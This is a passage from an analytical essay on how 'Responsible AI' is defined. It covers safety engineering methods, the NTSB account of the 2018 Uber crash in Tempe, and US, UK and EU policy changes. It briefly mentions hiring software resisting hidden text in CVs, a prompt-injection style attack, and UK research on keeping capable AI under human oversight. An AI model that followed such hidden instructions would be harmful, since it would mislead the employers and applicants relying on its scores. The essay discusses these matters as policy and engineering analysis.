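The story is invented, but the mechanism is plausible. The model might use only trip counts and repair dates, and its forecasts might be accurate. An engineer could prevent the harm with a purely technical requirement, such as a maximum waiting time for repairs to any lift, but she would write it only if she had first asked who used each lift and what alternatives they had. In a trial with 29 practitioners, those who read stories like this one spent about ten times as long identifying possible harms as those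 who read more ordinary stories, and they found more kinds of harm. The trial did not test whether the effect lasted.

### Safety engineering includes people

Safety engineers would routinely ask who uses the lift. In the approach they call system safety, the system includes its operators, their managers and sometimes the regulator, because any of them can cause or prevent an accident. An engineer who rejects vague principles may therefore still have to study people.

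One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson and colleagues developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, such as a death, and the hazards that could lead to them. She then diagrams who or what controls what, from the software up to the regulator. For each controller, she identifies when it would be dangerous to act, fail to act, act too early or too late, or act for too long or too short a time. Finally, she looks for reasons the controller might behave that way. For example, the software's model of the road may be wrong, or a driver may have stopped paying attention.

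An engineer applying the method to the lift would treat the maintenance schedule as a controller and a late repair as a dangerous action. The engineer would also ask what happened to David's complaints, since complaints are one way a manager learns that the schedule is wrong.

A company needs a way to keep doing this after the first analysis, usually a safety management system, which has four parts. The safety policy assigns responsibility, and risk management involves finding hazards and reducing them. Safety assurance means checking that the precautions still work, and safety promotion covers training and communication. An engineer can audit all four, though much of the audit concerns how staff behave.

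### The Uber test car

A death in Arizona is a hard test of the narrow definition. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. A human operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

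The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, while it was travelling at about 44 miles per hour.

| Seconds before impact | What the driving system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Classified Herzberg as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Classified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
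| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Recognised a bicycle in its path and held back from braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow down gradually |

Each time the system changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it kept failing to predict that she was crossing the road. It also assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk. It could still predict a crossing from their speed if it kept classifying them as pedestrians, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

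Uber deliberately added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over, but the system didn't alert her when the delay began. After the delay, it would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make it less severe.

The car would have had room to stop if its system had made a correct prediction when it classified Herzberg as a bicycle outside the car's path. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was then about 50 metres from the point of impact. The system limited its braking to 7 metres per second squared and built up to that level gradually, at 5 metres per second cubed, so a stop from 45 miles per hour takes about 42 metres. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was only about 22 metres away.

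Supporters of a narrow definition can fairly cite this part of the case. Losing track of a person whenever the software relabels her is a failure of robustness, and a tester could have found it by having someone push a bicycle across a test track at night. Fortune (2019) reported Uber's claim that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started to brake more than four seconds before the impact.

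But a test against the specification might have missed much of what went wrong. The driving system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, and the delay and the limits on braking worked as Uber had designed them. The design relied on the operator to make up for them, and that judgement about a person was wrong.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. Her phone was streaming a television show, and she looked down about six seconds before the crash and didn't look up until about one second before it. If she had been watching the road, she would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the impact. The investigators also found that Uber had assessed risks inadequately, supervised its operators poorly and done too little about automation complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works.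 They attributed all three to the company's inadequate safety culture.

The table arranges the investigators' findings in the way an STPA analyst might.

| Controller | Action needed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system | Brake in time | Mispredicted Herzberg's path, then delayed braking |
| Operator | Watch the road and take over | Looked at her phone |
| Uber's test unit | Check that operators were watching | Had video of them but rarely reviewed it |
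| State of Arizona | Review safety plans before allowing tests | Had no approval process focused on safety |

Uber had also removed protections that might have compensated for these failures. During tests, it switched off the car's factory-fitted collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them. Less than five months before the crash, it cut the operators in each car from two to one, according to Fortune. If each operator independently looked away 5% of the time, both would look away at once only 0.25% of the time, so removing one would leave the road unwatched 20 times as often. The real effect was probably smaller, because two people in the same car can grow complacent together, but no software test would have measured it. The test unit also had no separate safety division or formal safety plan.

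The scope of the narrow definition depends on what "safety" means. If it means only the behaviour of the software, the definition covers the tracking fault but not the probable cause. Safety engineers use the word more broadly, to include the operator's attention, the video reviews and the staffing of the car, which makes human oversight, one of the human-centred concerns, part of the technical work. After the crash, Uber addressed both the software and its oversight. It changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changed, put a second operator back in the car and began to monitor operators' attention in real time. The NTSB recommended that it also finish setting up a safety management system.

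Even the wider engineering meaning leaves out consent and accountability. Herzberg had not agreed to take part in a test, and the people of Tempe had little say in whether it took place on their roads. The investigators found that she had crossed illegally, away from a crosswalk, and that drugs might have impaired her judgement, but pedestrians do cross roads that way and a car has to be designed to handle it. The NTSB's report explains why she died, but the agency does not assign fault or legal liability.

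## How governments have narrowed or kept the broad meaning

Governments can write their definitions of Responsible AI into contracts, research agreements and laws, so a change of wording can affect thousands of systems. In 2025 and 2026, the United States and the United Kingdom removed fairness or bias from the stated aims of some of their main AI programmes. The European Union had made bias checks a legal duty in 2024, alongside requirements for accuracy and robustness.

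Governments can narrow the term for engineering or political reasons. Officials with engineering reasons would probably keep the requirements that testers can check and assign the rest to someone else. Those with political reasons are more likely to drop a topic because of its associations, and may drop technical requirements along with it. Many officials have both kinds of reason, so it helps to compare the texts before and after each change.

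### The Pentagon's five principles

In February 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five ethical principles for AI, which an advisory board had spent 15 months developing. They applied to both combat and non-combat work. The table summarises the principles listed in the department's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* and classifies each by the subject test, meaning whether it is about people or about how a system behaves.

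| Principle | What it requires | Type of concern |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Staff use judgement and care, and remain responsible for the AI they build and use | Human-centred |
| Equitable | The department takes deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias | Human-centred |
| Traceable | Staff understand the technology, and auditors can check its methods and data | Transparency |
| Reliable | Each system has defined uses, and testers check its safety, security and effectiveness for them | Technical |
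| Governable | Systems can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and staff can switch them off | Mostly technical |

"Responsible" describes the staff, as it does in Dignum's later definition. The reliability principle is close to what engineers want from a narrow definition, because a tester can check a system against its defined uses. The equity principle is weaker, because it calls for "deliberate steps" without limiting how much bias may remain.

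### The 2026 definition

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, issued a memorandum on AI strategy that included one paragraph "clarifying" Responsible AI (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) had no place there, and that the department must not use models whose ideological "tuning" interfered with truthful answers.

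Hegseth defined responsible AI in a speech at SpaceX. *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight, dates the speech to 12 January. Lopez's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying, "Gone are the days of equitable AI." Responsible AI would now mean "objectively truthful AI capabilities, employed securely and within the laws" that govern the department.

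This definition is narrower than the 2020 principles, but it differs from the narrow definition that engineers ask for because it includes security without mentioning reliability, robustness or safety. Truthfulness is a sensible requirement for a chatbot, but it fits other military software less well. A program that looks for tanks in drone footage might find a tank in one frame and lose it in the next, which would be a serious reliability failure that no explicit term of the definition covers. The definition also does not require anyone to be able to switch the program off.

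Dropping equity can also let technical faults go unnoticed, since a good average can hide a high error rate for a smaller group. If the army used software to predict which recruits will be injured in training, the 2020 principle would give an engineer a reason to check the results for men and women separately. Under the 2026 definition, she could still argue that software that misses more injuries to women is not truthful about them, but she would be arguing this in a department whose head had just rejected "equitable AI".

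### Truthfulness as a condition of purchase

Hegseth's memorandum came after a similar rule for the whole federal government, Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which President Trump signed in July 2025. According to the law firm McCarter & English (2026), the order directs agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty where information is incomplete.

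The first principle is partly technical, since a tester can check whether a model's historical claims are accurate and whether it flags uncertainty. The reasons for the order were openly political. Michigan Public (2025) quotes Trump saying Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models. The order describes DEI and related ideas as "an existential threat to reliable AI", but whether a model's outputs favour DEI has little to do with reliability in the engineering sense.

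Hegseth ordered two changes to military purchasing. The department's chief digital and AI officer had until 9 April 2026 to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a primary criterion for buying models. Another official had until 8 July to add the words "any lawful use" to contracts for AI services.

An objectivity benchmark is easy to write for some questions and very hard for others. Testers can agree on the year of a battle or the range of a missile. They may not agree on whether a neighbouring country's troop movements are a bluff, and the answer will not be known until it is too late to be useful. *Tech leader*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, quotes a similar objection that military AI needs accurate output, but that it is unclear what objectivity would mean when a model assesses an enemy's intentions or recommends targets. The memorandum does not answer this.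 Under the values test, a definition is technical if people with different values could agree that a system meets it, so objectivity is technical only for questions like the year of a battle or the range of a missile.

It is unclear whether the department met its deadline for the benchmarks. In 2026 its Defense Innovation Unit asked companies for a system to test AI models against benchmarks, including when the models are under attack and when they are working with human operators, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. Such a system could test objectivity, but it would be just as useful for testing reliability.

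The "any lawful use" clause reduces vendors' control over how the military uses their models. AI companies publish usage policies that forbid some applications, and the memorandum calls for models free of any such policy that might restrict lawful military use. For example, if a vendor forbade customers to let its model choose targets without a person's approval, but the law allowed that use, the department would want the restriction removed. Whether a person had to approve targets would then depend only on the law and the department's own rules.

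Other parts of the memorandum concern speed, for more practical reasons. Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a primary purchasing criterion too. In his view, the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is a real trade-off, since outdated software may put soldiers in more danger than imperfect new software.

But 30 days limits what testers can find out. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, a tester needs about 30,000 attempts without a failure, or 1,000 a day. That is feasible for automatic tests but not for exercises with troops. Hegseth also listed test and evaluation among the barriers to progress and, as Lopez reports, told the audience that "we are blowing up these barriers". A new board can waive any requirement that is not in a statute, which seems to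 include testing rules that the department set for itself. The memorandum therefore weakens a technical concern as well as a human-centred one.

### Whether the 2020 principles still apply

The five principles appear to remain in force, at least on paper. Hegseth's memorandum does not mention them, though it orders the chief digital and AI officer to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the new strategy. The department's web page on the principles is now marked as part of a historical collection, but this is not a repeal. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still described Responsible AI in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) as the approach that "implements DOD AI Ethical Principles".

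The department could reconcile most of the principles with the new strategy. It could even keep the "equitable" principle as a rule against unintended errors, though under a different name. It would find it harder to reconcile a promise to test systems throughout their life cycles with a policy that treats testing as a barrier.

A shortage of staff may matter more than the definition. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office that has overseen Responsible AI since 2022 had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. That month the department reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each person in the office. The GAO recommended that the department address its staffing needs and, for the forum where officials discuss Responsible AI problems, decide who does what and how often it meets.

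Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that officials also acknowledged that projects did not always closely follow the department's guidelines. The projects the GAO examined included weapons that recognise targets. These findings cannot show that the January definition caused the problems, because an office with seven empty posts in February must have been short of staff before the new policy could take effect.

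### A shorter list at NIST

NIST, whose risk framework lists a broad range of concerns, also runs a consortium of companies, universities and other organisations that work on measuring AI. In November 2023, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023) invited members to contribute expertise in at least one of 17 areas. The version NIST updated in October 2026 lists 11 areas.

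| Change | Areas of expertise |
|---|---|
| Removed | AI safety; trustworthy AI; responsible AI; AI fairness; socio-technical methods; red-teaming; human-AI teaming |
| Added | Security vulnerabilities |
| Kept | Ten areas, including explainability, governance, testing methods and economic analysis |

The stated purpose also changed. In 2023 it was to find measurements that would promote the "responsible use of safe and trustworthy AI", but the newer page mentions only "the development of super intelligence". The page uses "super intelligence" because Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

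The deletions do not follow the line between human-centred and technical concerns. A wish for a narrower, more technical list could explain removing "responsible AI", which is vague, and perhaps fairness. It would hardly explain removing safety and red-teaming, which are among the most technical items, while keeping economic analysis. Politics explains the pattern better. The administration associated safety with its predecessor's policy, and in 2025 it had already renamed NIST's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reports that by April 2025 Trump's directive to remove "ideological bias" from AI had begun to reach NIST's scientists and outside partners.

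In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and presented the change as an expansion, attributing the new name to wider goals that include innovation, adoption and the promotion of American AI. NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* add that much of the earlier work will continue. The six task groups give this claim some support. One will draft standards for checking whether a system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use. NIST's framework treats this validation as the base of trustworthiness. Another group will write templates for documenting data and models. A third restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security, which most researchers would call AI safety.

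One task group, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL), still has "bias" in its name. It will work with the research agency of the US intelligence services on misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack, so that intelligence analysts can use language models with confidence. None of these four problems is unequal treatment of people. The group on risks and impacts might study discrimination, but its published description does not mention it.

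It is hard to tell how far the consortium's testing has changed, because NIST has not published records of its meetings, goals or achievements, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Members cannot easily fill the gap. Their amended agreement limits public statements about the consortium to a fixed text, which refers to "innovative and secure" AI, and requires them to send any opinion article to NIST for clearance.

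The renamed institute's focus areas are further evidence that its priorities have changed. In March 2026 NIST (2026) listed five: spreading AI through the economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Two of these are about security, and none mentions safety or fairness.

The institute survived under its new name, though critics had feared it would close. In February 2025, when news outlets reported plans to dismiss up to 500 NIST employees, Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy and Technology warned that closing the institute would "undermine efforts to make sure that AI tools are safe and effective". Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the country would lose its means of spotting nuclear and biological risks from AI. Meyer (2025) quotes both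 in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency*. Both critics were defending the institute's technical work, so they would have objected even if fairness had never been among its concerns.

### From safety to security in Britain

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Its announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". It would study how people might use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, commit fraud or make images of child sexual abuse. Most of these examples are about protecting the public from people who use AI, rather than protecting a system from attackers.

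Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the same announcement that the institute's work "won't change". In a statement to Parliament, Kyle (2025) said the new name better reflected priorities the team had always had. However, the institute did gain a team to study criminal misuse, in partnership with the interior ministry.

Kyle explained the change more fully in a letter to the chair of the parliamentary science committee. He wrote that the new name matched what the public expected of such a body, and that his department was dealing with bias through other programmes, including the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports "socio-technical solutions to bias and discrimination". He also warned that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. Risk from the models themselves is a central concern of AI safety, and the institute continued to address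 it after the change of name. Its first grant fund, described in the UK government's *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*, offers up to £200,000 for research that includes keeping highly capable systems under human oversight and control.

This looks more like a division of labour than the American changes do, since Kyle kept the technical work and named who would handle bias. But there is no engineering reason to pair bias with freedom of speech, which is a political controversy rather than a property of software. The timing also made people suspicious. Days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign a declaration on AI at a summit in Paris, where the US vice president called for less regulation. Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* interpreted the new name as a hint that Britain would follow the United States in relying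 on innovation with little regulation.

How much testing for bias was lost depends on what the institute did before. If Kyle was right that it had always concentrated on security, little was lost. But Meyer reported that the institute would "no longer" focus on bias, which implies that it once had. In that case the loss could be significant, because a programme that funds remedies for bias does not necessarily test the newest models for it. The institute says it has since become part of the Cabinet Office, so it no longer belongs to the department that Kyle made responsible for bias.

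### The duties in the EU AI Act

The EU kept the broad meaning and turned much of it into law. The AI Act's stated aim is "human-centric and trustworthy" AI, though it does not define Responsible AI. Its preamble cites the seven principles of the EU's expert group. The Act imposes both human-centred and technical duties for high-risk systems, which include hiring software.

| Article | Duty of the provider | Example for hiring software |
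|---|---|---|
| 10 | Examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and correct them | Check whether old hiring records favour younger applicants |
| 13 | Give users enough information to interpret the output | Explain what a score means and when it is unreliable |
| 14 | Design the system so that people can oversee it | Let the recruiter overrule a score or stop the software |
| 15 | Achieve suitable accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | State the accuracy, and resist hidden text in CVs |

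Article 14 also requires providers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine, which is similar to the complacency that investigators found in the Uber crash. Article 26 requires the employer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. An applicant who suffers a significant adverse decision may ask for an explanation under Article 86. The Act therefore covers several of the duties that no software can perform.

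The comparison with the Pentagon is limited because the Act exempts AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. European armies can use definitions as narrow as Hegseth's without breaking the Act.

The Act also leaves some engineering questions open. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure, and it doesn't specify a measure of fairness. European standards bodies must turn the Act's duties into detailed specifications, and they have fallen behind schedule.

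The duties take effect in stages. The Act's bans, such as the one on most software that infers employees' emotions at work, have applied since February 2025, and its rules for providers of new general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The duties in the table were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them because the standards were late, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as lifts. Whether an employer already has to comply depends on whether and in what form the amendment was adopted. The Commission's reason was technical, and its proposal would delay the duties on accuracy and robustness by the same amount of time as the duties on bias and human oversight.
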